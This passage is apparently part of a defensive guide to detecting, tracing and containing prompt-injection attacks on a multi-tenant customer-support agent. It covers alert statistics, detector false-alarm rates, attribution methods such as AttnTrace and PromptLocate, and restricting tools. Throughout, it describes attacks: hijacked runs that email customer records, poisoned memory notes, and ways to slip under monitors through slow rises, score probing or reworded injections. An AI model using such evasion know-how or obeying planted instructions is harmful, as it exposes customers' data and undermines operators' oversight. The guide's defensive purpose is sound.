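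The correction matters more for smaller rises. Many teams set an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean. Under the Poisson model that limit is 260, and this operator's counts would exceed it on about one ordinary day in fifteen. With the measured variance the limit is 304, and an ordinary day should exceed it about once in two years. In practice this should happen somewhat more often, because real counts have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

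The test can only show that something changed. If all the extra halts are attacks, 140 of the 340 halts are attacks and precision is 41 per cent. At 80 per cent recall, 140 true halts imply about 175 hostile segments, so the detector missed about 35 instead of the usual four. If all the extra halts are false alarms, only 16 of the 340 are attacks and precision is about 5 per cent.

The easiest way to tell an attack from a rise in false alarms is to read some of the halts, and an hour of reading settles more than any refinement of the statistics. In a random sample of 30 halts, a responder should find about 12 attacks if the extra halts come from an attack and one or two if they are false alarms. A rule that treats six or more as a sign of an attack would be wrong less than one time in a hundred in either case. The extra halts may also be a mix of the two, and splitting the halts by source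 will narrow this down.

### Rates and slow rises

Counts mislead when traffic changes. The operator's normal rate is 216 halts per 200,000 segments, or 0.108 per cent. If it screened 315,000 segments on the day in question, 340 halts is exactly what it should expect. On a quiet Sunday with 60,000 segments, it should expect 65, so 130 halts would be about four standard deviations too many even though the weekday limit of 304 is nowhere near. The comparison should therefore be

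*z* = (*x* − *np*) ÷ √(*φnp*),

where *x* is the day's halts, *n* the segments screened, *p* the normal rate and *φ* the measured ratio of variance to mean.

If an engineer changes the scaffolding to split tool results into segments half as long, the number of segments rises and the rate per segment may fall, even though the attacks haven't changed. The operator should therefore also track halts per run, which such a change affects less.

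A fixed limit compares each day with a set value. A moving average compares it with recent days, for example the previous 28. A cumulative sum adds up small excesses until they become large. For this operator, with *S* as the running total, a reasonable version is

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + today's halts − 231),

with an alarm when *S* passes 147. The 231 is the normal 216 plus an allowance of about half a standard deviation, and 147 is five standard deviations. On days with different traffic, the expected count for that day replaces 216.

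| Method | One day with 340 halts | A lasting rise of 30 halts a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 304 | Alarm the same day | Alarm after about 40 days on average | Becomes wrong as normal behaviour changes |
| 28-day moving average plus 88 | Alarm the same day | Probably no alarm | Absorbs a slow attack into the baseline |
| Cumulative sum | Total reaches 109, no alarm | Alarm after about 10 days | Drifts into false alarms if the baseline is wrong |

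The moving average is the most popular of these methods and the easiest to evade. An attacker who raises the daily number of halts by two each day stays only 29 above the 28-day average, about one standard deviation, and can double the operator's daily halts in 108 days without setting off an alarm. Operators that use a moving average should leave days under investigation out of it. Most teams could reasonably combine a fixed limit on the rate with a cumulative sum, since each is good at detecting changes that the other misses.

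None of these methods can detect a small attack. If attackers went from sending 20 segments a day to 40, the operator would see 16 more halts a day, about half a standard deviation, and the cumulative sum would take about a month to detect the increase. A careful attacker does not need to send many segments. The 08:41 run that emailed the furniture company's refund list produced no halt.

### Harmless reasons for a rise

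Responders should rule out ordinary explanations for the alerts before anyone disables a tool. Most of these checks take minutes if the operator has kept the detector version, the score and the full text for every halt.

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| New detector version or threshold | Run a stored sample of last week's segments through the old and new settings |
| New tenant | Recalculate the rate without tenants that joined in the past month |
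| Changed document format | Convert an old document to the new format and compare its two scores |
| Security-related text | Read whether the flagged text gives the agent an instruction or only discusses attacks |
| Internal red-team exercise | Match the halts to the exercise's registered accounts and times |
| Retries | Group halts by the hash of the flagged text and count distinct texts |

Retries are the easiest cause to check and can account for a large share of the excess. A scheduled job that fetches one flagged document and tries again every five minutes causes 12 halts an hour, so it could produce the whole excess of 124 in a little over ten hours. Responders should then compare the number of distinct texts with the usual number of distinct texts, because the normal baseline includes retries too. They should still read the repeated document, because it may be an attack.

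A new detector version can change the number of halts even if its overall quality is the same. Shire and Kim trained the same model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and chose the best threshold for each copy on a validation set. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator who installs a retrained detector but keeps the old threshold of 0.80 may therefore get a very different number of halts. Hastily lowering the threshold after an incident may have the same effect.

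Formatting also has a large effect on false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested a detector called Sheltron that takes a label for the type of text it is given. When the label was "other" instead of "tool result", its false-positive rate on harmless customer-service records rose from 4.4 to 85.6 per cent. For another detector, PIGuard, stripping structured records down to their values, without field names, cut the false-positive rate from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, with almost no change in recall at the same threshold. A software update that changes how the ticket tool labels its output could therefore cause a spike in false alarms even if the text a human sees stays the same.

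A red team is a group that attacks its own company's systems to test them. When a detector flags one of these attacks, the detection is correct but there is no incident, so the operator should leave the attacks out of the incident count but include them when measuring recall. Responders should identify them by the account used and the test schedule. If responders rely on a special phrase in the test attacks, an outside attacker who learns it can add it to real attacks so that responders dismiss them as tests.

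An innocent explanation for part of a rise does not explain the rest. If a new tenant accounts for 60 of the 124 extra halts, the remaining 64 are about 2.2 standard deviations, which is below the limit. If the tenant accounts for only 20, the remaining 104 are still well above the limit, and the investigation continues.

### How often detectors fire on harmless text

Security-related text deserves the most attention because detectors are particularly bad at classifying it. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) made the problem measurable by introducing NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". Li and Liu found these words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, then had a language model write the sentences. One asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. The open-source detectors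 of the time raised false alarms on more than 40 per cent of the sentences.

Newer models do better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for general safety filters, which look for many kinds of harmful content. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one or two trigger words and 2.65 per cent of those with three (three sentences out of 113). Granite flagged 1.77 per cent of sentences with one trigger word and 10.62 per cent of those with three. But a low false-alarm rate is less impressive if the filter also misses attacks. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small model in the same family as Llama Guard 4, caught only 42 per cent of injections in Shire and Kim's main test.

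NotInject consists of short sentences, but a deployed agent mostly reads records and documents. Liu therefore ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any language model or attack, so every result was harmless. AgentDojo covers office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline, so it is the closer match to the invented operator. The last column below comes from Shire and Kim, who collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts or similar subjects.

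| Detector | Flagged in AgentDojo | Flagged in τ-bench | Flagged among security-related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | Not tested |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | Not tested |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 21.6% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | Not tested |

False alarms interrupt more work than these rates suggest, because one false alarm can block a whole task. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 80 per cent of the customer-service tasks. It flagged only 1.2 per cent of business emails and 0.5 per cent of web pages, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary prose would not have seen the problem.

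A detector chosen for its score on NotInject may still raise false alarms on other kinds of harmless text. Li and Liu designed InjecGuard specifically to avoid false alarms on trigger words, and Liu found that it gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input. Yet PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password change.

The zeros in the table are also uncertain. A detector with no false alarms in 1,533 outputs could still have a true rate of up to about 0.2 per cent, which would give the invented operator 400 false halts a day. Both benchmarks also use simulated records that are tidier than real ones. Liu expects the ranking of detectors by false alarms to hold better than the exact rates, which seems right, since the ranking was largely the same on both benchmarks.

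A change in the mix of tenants can raise the number of false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost no tool outputs but 15 per cent of the security-related prompts. The rate was 10 per cent for prompts from public collections, without those that Shire and Kim wrote to provoke false alarms. At 10 per cent, a new tenant that sends 1,200 such texts a day would add about 120 false halts, nearly the whole excess on the day with 340. Shire and Kim caution that their prompts are a stress test and do not estimate the rate in normal traffic, so this calculation applies only to tenants whose customers write about security.

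Raising the threshold is unlikely to fix these false alarms. In one training run of Shire and Kim's best detector, 32 per cent of the harmless security-related prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so any threshold that let them through would also let through many attacks. Training on more harmless prompts that resemble attacks cut the false-alarm rate from 48 to 0.1 per cent on the specially written prompts, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 per cent on the public ones.

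### How common attacks are in the wild

An operator can also check whether attacks are rising everywhere, which would make an attack a more plausible cause of the extra alerts. The best public evidence is Google's search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. In the search, published in April 2026, Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted its page, and checked the results by hand. They found that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

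The study shows that more people are planting hostile instructions on public pages. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. The few that tried to steal data were crude. But Google published the relative change without the counts, and its search for known phrases would miss unusual wording. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, so it contains no support tickets or private email. A page in the archive also doesn't show that any agent read the text or obeyed it.

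Google, like the operator, had to deal with false alarms. Its simple search for injection phrases mostly found research papers, educational posts and security articles, so it needed two more stages of filtering.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) uses detections in customers' traffic, which is closer to what an operator sees. Detections of long malicious inputs rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1 per cent of observed prompts, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point Research argues that long inputs are more typical of agents and outside content, so the rise suggests that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat.

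That may be true, but a detection is not a confirmed attack, and the passage doesn't give the number of customers or prompts. The company also notes that prompts grew longer over the period as agents brought in web pages, documents and tool results. Longer prompts can raise detections even without more attacks, because many detectors split a long text into windows and flag it if any window scores too high. If the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent per window, a text with five windows triggers a false alarm about 0.5 per cent of the time, five times as often as a text with one window. The published figures don't show whether this happened in Check Point's data. Check Point also sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the more alarming reading.

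The measured rate of injections depends heavily on what is counted. The same report cites a study that found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or one in 78,000, which is far below 1 per cent of prompts. Neither figure can replace an operator's own estimate of how many of its segments are hostile.

A coordinated campaign would matter more to an operator than a general rise in attacks, because one template can reach many tenants at once. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. If many of the 340 halts involved near-identical texts, that would be better evidence of an attack than any industry statistic.

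If attacks on the invented operator rose at Google's growth rate of 32 per cent over three months, it would receive about 26 hostile segments a day instead of 20, and see five more halts. Growth of that size cannot explain 124 extra halts overnight.

Attempts are also much more common than successes. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) analyses a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. The full attack succeeded in 0.8 per cent of submissions in the first phase and 0.3 per cent in the second. Contestants could try repeatedly against several defences, so these rates do not transfer to a support agent. They are still a reason to grade an incident by what the agent did rather than by the number of halts.

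### Why a quiet detector proves little

When halts return to normal, the attackers may have left, or they may have found wording that the detector does not recognise. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless text. PIGuard then caught 95 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code, but only 2 per cent of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data contained many BIPIA inputs. Even these figures are optimistic, because the attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the detector.

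Suppose the invented operator's attackers make a similar change, and the detector's recall falls from 80 per cent to 2 per cent. If they still send 20 hostile segments a day, true halts fall from 16 a day to fewer than one, and total halts fall from 216 to about 200, roughly half a standard deviation. The detector now misses nearly all of these attacks, but the daily chart looks normal, perhaps slightly better.

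A lack of alerts can also have more mundane causes. An engineer may have added a tool whose results bypass the detector, or the detector may time out on long documents and let them through. To check for such gaps, the operator should compare the number of segments that reached the model with the number that the detector scored. An attack that has already succeeded can also stop producing alerts. For example, the refund note in the furniture company's memory may never trigger a halt.

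Reading random unflagged segments will not help much. If there are four missed attacks among 200,000 segments, a reviewer who reads 1,000 segments has about a 2 per cent chance of finding a missed attack. If she finds none, there could still be up to 600 missed attacks a day.

Sending known attacks through a test tenant is more informative. If the detector catches 40 out of 50, its recall on those attacks is 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points, and the operator can spot a broken detector the same day from a sudden drop in recall. The test still covers only attacks that the operator knows about, so it needs new examples regularly. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection cannot be solved once and then left alone.

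The operator should also look for the effects of an attack, because those depend less on wording. A list of emails to addresses new to the tenant, or of refunds to accounts that appear in several unrelated tickets, could have exposed the 08:41 run without the detector.

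## Tracing alerts to a tool, a memory namespace or a tenant's input

On the day with 340 halts, the invented operator's responders can narrow the search before reading much text by finding which part of the traffic produced the extra halts. Of the 340, 150 came from a ticket-import connector, a tool that fetches tickets from the tenants' ticketing systems.

### Comparing rates

The connector supplied 20,000 of the day's 200,000 segments, so the detector fired on 0.75 per cent of them, against the usual 0.1 per cent. The other 180,000 segments produced 190 halts, a normal rate of 0.106 per cent. At its usual rate the connector would have caused 20 halts, so it caused 130 more than expected. The rest of the traffic caused about six fewer than expected, which brings the day's excess to 124.

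Tenant A accounts for 90 of the connector's 150 halts because it supplied 12,000 of the connector's 20,000 segments. Its halt rate is 0.75 per cent, the same as the rate for the other tenants that use the connector.

| | Through the connector | All other traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A | 90 of 12,000 (0.75%) | 19 of 18,000 (0.106%) | 109 of 30,000 (0.36%) |
| Other tenants | 60 of 8,000 (0.75%) | 171 of 162,000 (0.106%) | 231 of 170,000 (0.14%) |

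Tenant A's total rate is 2.7 times that of the others, even though the rates are equal in each of the other columns. This is confounding: tenant A gets 40 per cent of its segments through the connector and the others get under 5 per cent, so whatever is wrong with the connector affects tenant A most. A responder who looked only at the totals might block tenant A and leave the connector running for everyone else.

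She should also split the other 60 halts by tenant. If 58 of them belong to tenant B, the problem is limited to two tenants. If they are spread across tenants in proportion to traffic, the connector is the common source.

Alerts that share a connector may be false alarms caused by a change its maker made to the output format. Alternatively, somebody may have tampered with the server, or a stranger may have filed the same hostile ticket with every tenant. Reading a sample of the halts should show whether the format change is the cause. To distinguish the other two, the responder can open a flagged ticket directly in the tenant's ticketing system. The connector added the hostile paragraph if it appears only in the connector's copy, and passed it on if it appears in both.

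### When one tenant has nearly all the halts

Suppose instead that 148 of the connector's 150 halts belong to tenant A. Tenant A's halt rate through the connector is then 1.23 per cent, while the other tenants have two halts in 8,000 segments, or 0.025 per cent. They would normally have about eight, but the difference means little with numbers this small. Since the connector works normally for the other tenants, the source must be something only tenant A has, such as its ticket queue, connector settings or an unusual ticket format.

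The connector's total is 150 halts in 20,000 segments in both cases, so the operator needs the split by tenant to tell them apart. The operator may have to restrict the connector for everybody in the first case, but can cut off just one queue in the second.

Tenant A's other traffic still has 19 halts in 18,000 segments, which is normal, so its employees' messages and its other tools are probably not involved. If its rate had risen in every tool, the responder would suspect something that all its runs share, such as a memory namespace.

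Checking enough combinations will turn up some with alarming rates. An operator with 40 tools and 50 tenants has 2,000 tool-tenant pairs, and about three of them would exceed a limit of three standard deviations on an ordinary day. The real number would be higher, because most pairs have an expected count below one halt a day, and a single document with a few retries is enough to exceed the limit. Responders should therefore rank pairs by excess halts, the observed number minus the expected number. A tool with one halt in ten segments has a rate of 10 per cent but an excess of only about one.

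### Finding the first appearance

After using the rates to identify the route, responders can look for the text by grouping halts with near-identical wording. They can use the same containment measure as in the search for missed runs. Comparing every pair among 340 halts takes 57,630 comparisons, which a computer finishes quickly. If 132 of the connector's 150 halts contain the same 60-word paragraph and the other 18 have nothing in common, the 132 look like one attack, and the 18 are close to the connector's usual 20 or so halts.

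Tickets also share signatures, legal notices and fields that the ticketing system adds, so a long footer can put unrelated tickets into one group. Removing word sequences that are common in unflagged tickets prevents most of this. If the attacker has reworded every copy, the responder can group the tickets by email address, link or account number instead.

Once she has the shared paragraph, she should search all stored segments for it, not only those that caused halts, and sort the matches by time. The first halt might have come at 10:20 on Tuesday, but the first copy may have arrived on Sunday in another tenant's queue and scored 0.71. The Sunday ticket may also contain details that the attacker later removed, such as the sender's address.

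Searching and reading can both miss some injected text. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, separates instructions that a reviewer can understand directly from those that must first be translated, decoded or reconstructed. It also separates unconditional instructions from those that take effect only under a stated condition. A conditional instruction might sit in a tenant's documents for weeks until somebody asks about refunds, so the date the agent misbehaved is weak evidence of when the text arrived.

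### Following a memory entry back

Memory causes the same delay. If nobody had found the refund note, the detector might have fired on it a week later, when the scaffolding loaded it. A count of halts by location would list that halt under the memory namespace, although the hostile text came in through the ticket tool.

The responder can follow it back in four steps:

1. Open the memory entry and read the identifier of the run that wrote it.
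2. Open that run's saved context and list everything the model had read before it wrote the entry. For the 08:41 run, this includes a tool result with twelve tickets.
3. Find the text that led to the entry, here the paragraph in ticket 4471.
4. Find out who supplied the text. If it was an older memory entry, repeat the process with that entry.

A search forwards, for entries derived from the note, belongs to the repair of the agent's memory.

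If the operator didn't record which run wrote the entry, the responder can use the time it was written to narrow the search. The agent makes 10,000 runs a day, or about seven a minute, and few of those running at 08:43 could have written to the furniture company's namespace. Searching for the note's wording is less reliable because the model wrote the note in its own words, but the refund account number should be the same in the note and its source. An operator that deletes full text after 30 days should keep the provenance of a memory entry, including a copy of the text it came from, for as long as the entry exists. Otherwise, the responder may trace an old entry to a run whose text has been deleted.

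When a run is long, the responder also needs to find where the agent departed from its task. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, automate this by searching backwards from a suspicious step. A small language model judges whether each step fits the task. The search ends only after several fitting steps in a row, because a hijacked agent can do something useful by accident. For each step that does not fit, the model lists what the agent changed and whether the change can be undone.

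The method needs another detector to supply the suspicious step. It also assumes every step after the first bad one is bad, although El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge that real runs can alternate between good and bad steps. If a hijacked agent does enough ordinary work between two hostile actions, the walk could stop too early, so a responder should check a few steps beyond where it stops.

In the 08:41 run, the first step that did not fit was the lookup of customers with open refunds. Nothing the model read after that step can have caused it, which leaves the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the employee's request, the loaded memory and the twelve tickets.

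### Locating the responsible text by removal

A person can read twelve tickets, but some contexts contain tens of thousands of words, and researchers have developed several ways to find the responsible passage automatically. The most direct way is to remove a passage and see whether the model still produces the same output. If *P*(*y* | *C*) is the probability that the model produces output *y* from context *C*, the leave-one-out score of passage *i* is

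score of *i* = *P*(*y* | *C*) − *P*(*y* | *C* without *i*).

For the 08:41 run, *y* would be the call that emailed the refund list. Removing ticket 4471 should make that call much less likely.

The score fails when an attacker sends two copies of an instruction. Removing either copy leaves the other in place, so both score close to zero. Testing each passage alone solves this but misses an instruction split between two passages. Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both cases by averaging a passage's effect over every combination of the others. Twelve tickets have 4,096 combinations, which is manageable. A hundred passages have about 10³⁰, so practical methods sample them. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a simple linear model to the results. *TracLLM* (2025) uses a guided search to concentrate on promising passages and combines several kinds of score.

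Attention-based tracing avoids most of the reruns. When a language model computes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that governs how much that token contributes. A simple tracing method averages the weights between each passage and the output. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in this method. Only a few tokens in an important passage receive much attention, so averaging over the whole passage dilutes their weights. Attention also spreads out when several passages lead the model towards the same output. The paper proves that if *m* tokens look identical to the model, none of them can receive more than 1/*m* of the attention. An attacker who plants ten copies of a malicious passage therefore makes each copy look less important.

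AttnTrace averages only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random samples of the context, each containing 40 per cent of the passages, so that fewer copies compete in each sample.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on documents averaging about 11,000 to 18,000 words. They inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places, cut the text into 100-word passages, and had each method select the five passages most responsible for the model's output. The results below are for one of three question-answering and summary datasets, with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained hostile text, and recall is the share of hostile passages that the method selected.

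| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite the texts it used | 22% | 17% | 2.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192.1 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 68% | 55% | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 72% | 60% | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 403.7 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4.2 |
| Simple average of attention | 77% | 63% | 2.1 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 21.7 |

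No method could reach full recall, because some instructions were split across two passages, which left more than five hostile passages to find. Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, but the test favoured this approach because every copy of the instruction worked by itself. When two passages had to work together, AttnTrace and TracLLM both found 98 per cent of the hostile passages, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

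The poor result for citations suggests that responders may get a wrong answer if they ask the agent why it acted. A stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B might cite sources more accurately, but the hostile text can still tell it to cite something else.

Most operators buy access to a closed model and cannot see its attention weights, but AttnTrace can use a different, open model to analyse the same context and output. With GPT-5 as the attacked model and three copies of the hostile instruction in the context, it found 92 per cent of the hostile passages. Removing the passages it identified cut the attack's success rate from 60 per cent to zero. In a test similar to the problem of a poisoned namespace, Wang and colleagues also ran it on a healthcare agent that had three planted texts in its memory and retrieved 50 texts per query. They report high precision and recall.

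AttnTrace also reports an attack on its own method, using a hostile text optimised to receive little attention while still producing the attacker's answer. The method found the text in every successful attack. The hostile text's attention measure stayed above about 0.3, while harmless passages usually scored below 0.1. This is encouraging, but each test used one hostile text at the end of the context, and attackers may find better methods than the one tested.

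### Trained locators

A trained locator looks for text that resembles an injection, without using information about what the agent did. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best-documented example, took an existing detector and trained it further on fragments, because a detector for whole documents performs badly on short pieces. Even after this training, the detector missed 63 per cent of hostile fragments when it examined them one at a time.

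PromptLocate therefore examines groups. Suppose ticket 4471 is the eighth of the twelve tickets. The detector checks tickets 1 to 6 together and finds nothing, then flags tickets 1 to 9. It flags 1 to 8 but not 1 to 7, so the eighth ticket is hostile. This takes four checks, and the earlier tickets give the detector some context. The program then removes the eighth ticket and repeats the search on the rest, in case more are hostile.

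The last step looks for material that accompanies an injected instruction but contains no instruction, such as text the attacker wants the model to process. A small language model measures how predictable the later text is from the earlier text. If leaving out a passage makes the later text more predictable, the passage probably does not belong.

In the main test, which combined seven ordinary tasks with seven injected ones, PromptLocate had word-level precision and recall of 95 to 100 per cent against seven kinds of attack. On AgentDojo, it found 96 per cent of the injected words in banking tasks but only 73 per cent in messaging tasks. Removing what it found still cut the attack's success rate in messaging from 92 to 5 per cent, so it had usually found the words the attack depended on. An average case took 11 seconds on a modest graphics card and 5.8 seconds on a faster one.

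Jia and colleagues ran another test that is closer to a ticket queue. They took 30 products with seven genuine reviews each and added three more reviews to each product, with a hostile instruction split across the three. Depending on the attack, PromptLocate missed 2 or 4 per cent of the hostile reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of the genuine ones. The same trained detector missed 32 or 64 per cent when it read each review separately. Every review has an author, so finding the hostile reviews also identifies the accounts that posted them. The same would work for tickets, and splitting an instruction over two tickets would help an attacker less than he expects.

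Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks to evade PromptLocate, for example by adding full stops to break up the instruction or mixing genuine text into the injected material. The similarity between the located text and the true injection, measured by the longest sequence of words they share, fell from about 0.97 to between 0.86 and 0.96. After the located text was removed, no attack succeeded more than 9 per cent of the time. Evasion also weakened two of the eight attacks, which worked only 14 per cent of the time even before removal. But PromptLocate misses any attack that its underlying detector misses. And a customer who falsely reports that a sofa arrived damaged may get a refund without giving the agent any instruction, so there is no injected text to locate.

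*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, a successor that combines attention with a small trained neural network. The network finds the stretch of context that a tool call depends on, much as image software finds an object in a photograph. The program then looks up which provider supplied that stretch and whether the provider has the authority to cause the call. For instance, a ticket's text should not be able to cause an email of customer records.

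They tested it on hostile tool descriptions and hostile tool results, using ten configurations of small open models. On average, it caught 93.4 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless cases. On one of the models, it caught 92.7 per cent and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent, while TracLLM caught 90.0 per cent and wrongly flagged 12.9 per cent. These error rates are acceptable if responders use the tool only on halts they are already investigating. They are too high for screening all traffic, since one check in each of the hypothetical operator's 10,000 daily runs would give about 670 false alarms a day.

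AttnLocate needs access to the model's internal weights, and Gao and colleagues report no test against attackers who try to evade it. It also caught a smaller share of attacks as contexts grew, falling from 97 per cent in the shortest to 86 per cent in the longest. *MINE* (2026) notes that earlier tests of prompt injection mainly used contexts of 100 to 300 words, and introduces a set of 694 cases that average about 4,000 words. The 2,000-word tool result in the 08:41 run is much longer than the contexts in those earlier tests, so operators should try a locator on their own long segments before relying on it.

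Whichever method she uses, the responder should confirm the result by rerunning the saved context with and without the suspected passage, in a test environment with fake tools. If the agent tries to send the email in 14 of 20 runs with the passage and in none of 20 without it, the passage almost certainly caused the attempt. If the agent never tries to send the email, even with the passage, the result is inconclusive, because an attack that works 5 per cent of the time would fail in all 20 runs about 36 per cent of the time.

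### Patterns and likely sources

The following patterns suggest where to look first, and the last column gives a check that could prove the suspicion wrong.

| Pattern of halts | Likely source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One tool's rate rises for all its tenants | The tool or the service behind it | Compare its output with the original records |
| One tenant's rate rises in one tool | A queue, mailbox or folder that the tool reads for that tenant | Compare the tenant's settings and formats with those of others |
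| One tenant's user messages cause the halts | A user, or someone whose text users paste in | Look for quoted emails and count the logins involved |
| The same text reaches many tenants through several tools | An outside campaign | Find the first copy and its sender |
| Halts occur at the start of runs, before any tool call | A memory entry or a tool description | Compare the loaded text with last week's version |
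| Halts continue after the hostile document is gone | A memory entry that an earlier run wrote | Follow the entry back to that run |
| Halts occur only for requests on one subject | A conditional instruction, or harmless text that resembles an attack | Read the text, then rerun with and without it |
| Rates rise for every tool and tenant | A change to the detector | Rescore old segments with the previous version |

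### The Coalition's playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI builds the search for a source into its sample playbook for prompt injection. The playbook uses CACAO, a standard format for security procedures that software can run. Once a scan has found an injection, the responder or program determines the "injection vector", the channel through which the text arrived, and follows one of three branches:

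- For user input, suspend the user's session and have a person review the prompt history.
- For web context, which covers retrieved documents, apply stricter checks to the documents, rank them again or remove content.
- For agent configuration, take the agent offline and start a security review.

All three branches then alert the company's security team and log the incident. Matching the response to the source is sensible because a hostile document does not justify suspending the employee who asked for a summary, and suspending her session would leave the document in place.

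The Coalition's separate playbook for attacks on memory starts with monitoring new memory entries. If an entry looks suspicious, responders suspend access to that part of the memory, isolate the session, and send analysts a memory snapshot and the trace logs. The analysts compare the entry with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel it.

The weakness is that the prompt-injection playbook ends when somebody logs the incident, without a step to check whether the hijacked run wrote to memory. A responder following it would treat the furniture company's ticket as web context and filter it, but the refund note would remain in memory. CACAO lets one playbook start another, so an operator can fix this by running the memory playbook whenever a traced run has saved an entry.

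Tool descriptions also don't fit neatly into the existing branches. A hostile description from an outside MCP server is closest to agent configuration, but treating it that way would take the invented operator's agent offline and interrupt every tenant because of one tool. An operator with many tenants should add a branch for tools so that it can disable the one server and leave the agent running.

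### A hostile tenant or a relay

If tenant A has 148 of the connector's 150 halts, the operator still has to decide whether tenant A is the attacker. A tenant that passes on a stranger's hostile ticket looks the same in the rate table as one that writes hostile text itself. The channel doesn't identify the author either, because an employee who pastes a customer's email into the chat sends it as user input. AttnLocate can identify the ticket tool as the provider of a hostile passage, but not the stranger who filed the ticket. By default it also gives users more authority than outside providers, so it would not normally treat a hostile tenant's own messages as unauthorised.

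Who wrote the text is the best evidence of whether a tenant is the attacker or a relay. If the 148 halts come from tickets that three outside addresses submitted through a public form, tenant A is probably a relay. If they come from messages typed under its employees' logins, the responder should look at what the instructions ask for. The paragraph in ticket 4471 would have exposed the furniture company's own customers, which the company had no reason to want. A message asking for another tenant's records or the operator's hidden instructions could benefit the tenant that sent it.

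Repetition also helps distinguish relayed attacks from someone testing the detector. Relayed attacks often arrive as copies of one text. Someone testing the detector tends to send many variations from the same login and keep those that score lower, for example 0.95, then 0.88, then 0.79, which is just below the invented operator's threshold. A customer's curious employee might send a few variations without meaning harm, but sixty in an evening are harder to excuse.

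An attacker may also have stolen an employee's login. The operator should check where and when the account signed in, and phone the tenant's security contact on a number already on file, since the attacker may be reading messages sent to the account. Suspending that login is a reasonable precaution until this is clear, but blocking the whole tenant is a much bigger step and would punish the victim if tenant A only relayed the attack. Tenant A needs a copy of the hostile paragraph and the addresses that sent it, so it can remove the tickets and stop more from arriving.

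## Restricting tools and restoring them

Once responders know how the hostile text reached the agent, they have to cut off that route without doing more damage than the attacker. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers who improvise kill an agent and corrupt the data that later steps depend on, or isolate a database and take down production. Saul recommends deciding in advance, for each component, what the containment options are, how each would harm the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm.

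### Eight steps, from mild to strict

| Step | What it stops | What it breaks | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the tool's results | Recognisable hostile text on its way to the model | Harmless tickets that match the filter go missing | Remove the filter and rerun the affected requests |
| Require human approval | Harmful calls that a careful reviewer notices | Speed, especially at night | Lift the requirement and clear the queue |
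| Make the tool read-only | New changes through that tool | Replies, refunds and updates | Restore write permission |
| Disable the tool for one tenant | That tenant's exposure to the tool | That tenant's work with it | Re-enable it for the tenant |
| Disable the tool for all tenants | Everyone's exposure to the tool | Everyone's work with it | Re-enable it in stages |
| Revoke its credentials | Any use of the account, including by a thief | Whatever else shares the account | Issue new credentials |
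| Block outbound traffic | Transfers to outside addresses | Tools that rely on outside services | Reopen destinations one at a time |
| Stop the agent | All new actions | All tenants' work, including half-finished tasks | Restart it after checking those tasks |

The order is approximate. Revoking the credentials of a tool that one tenant uses does less damage than disabling a tool that everybody shares. The right step also depends on where the fault lies. Suppose three outside addresses submitted all of tenant A's hostile tickets through a public form. Withholding those addresses' tickets would disrupt tenant A's work very little. Disabling the connector for tenant A would remove 12,000 segments a day from its work, and disabling it for everyone would remove 20,000. But if somebody has tampered with the connector itself, the responder has to disable it for everyone.

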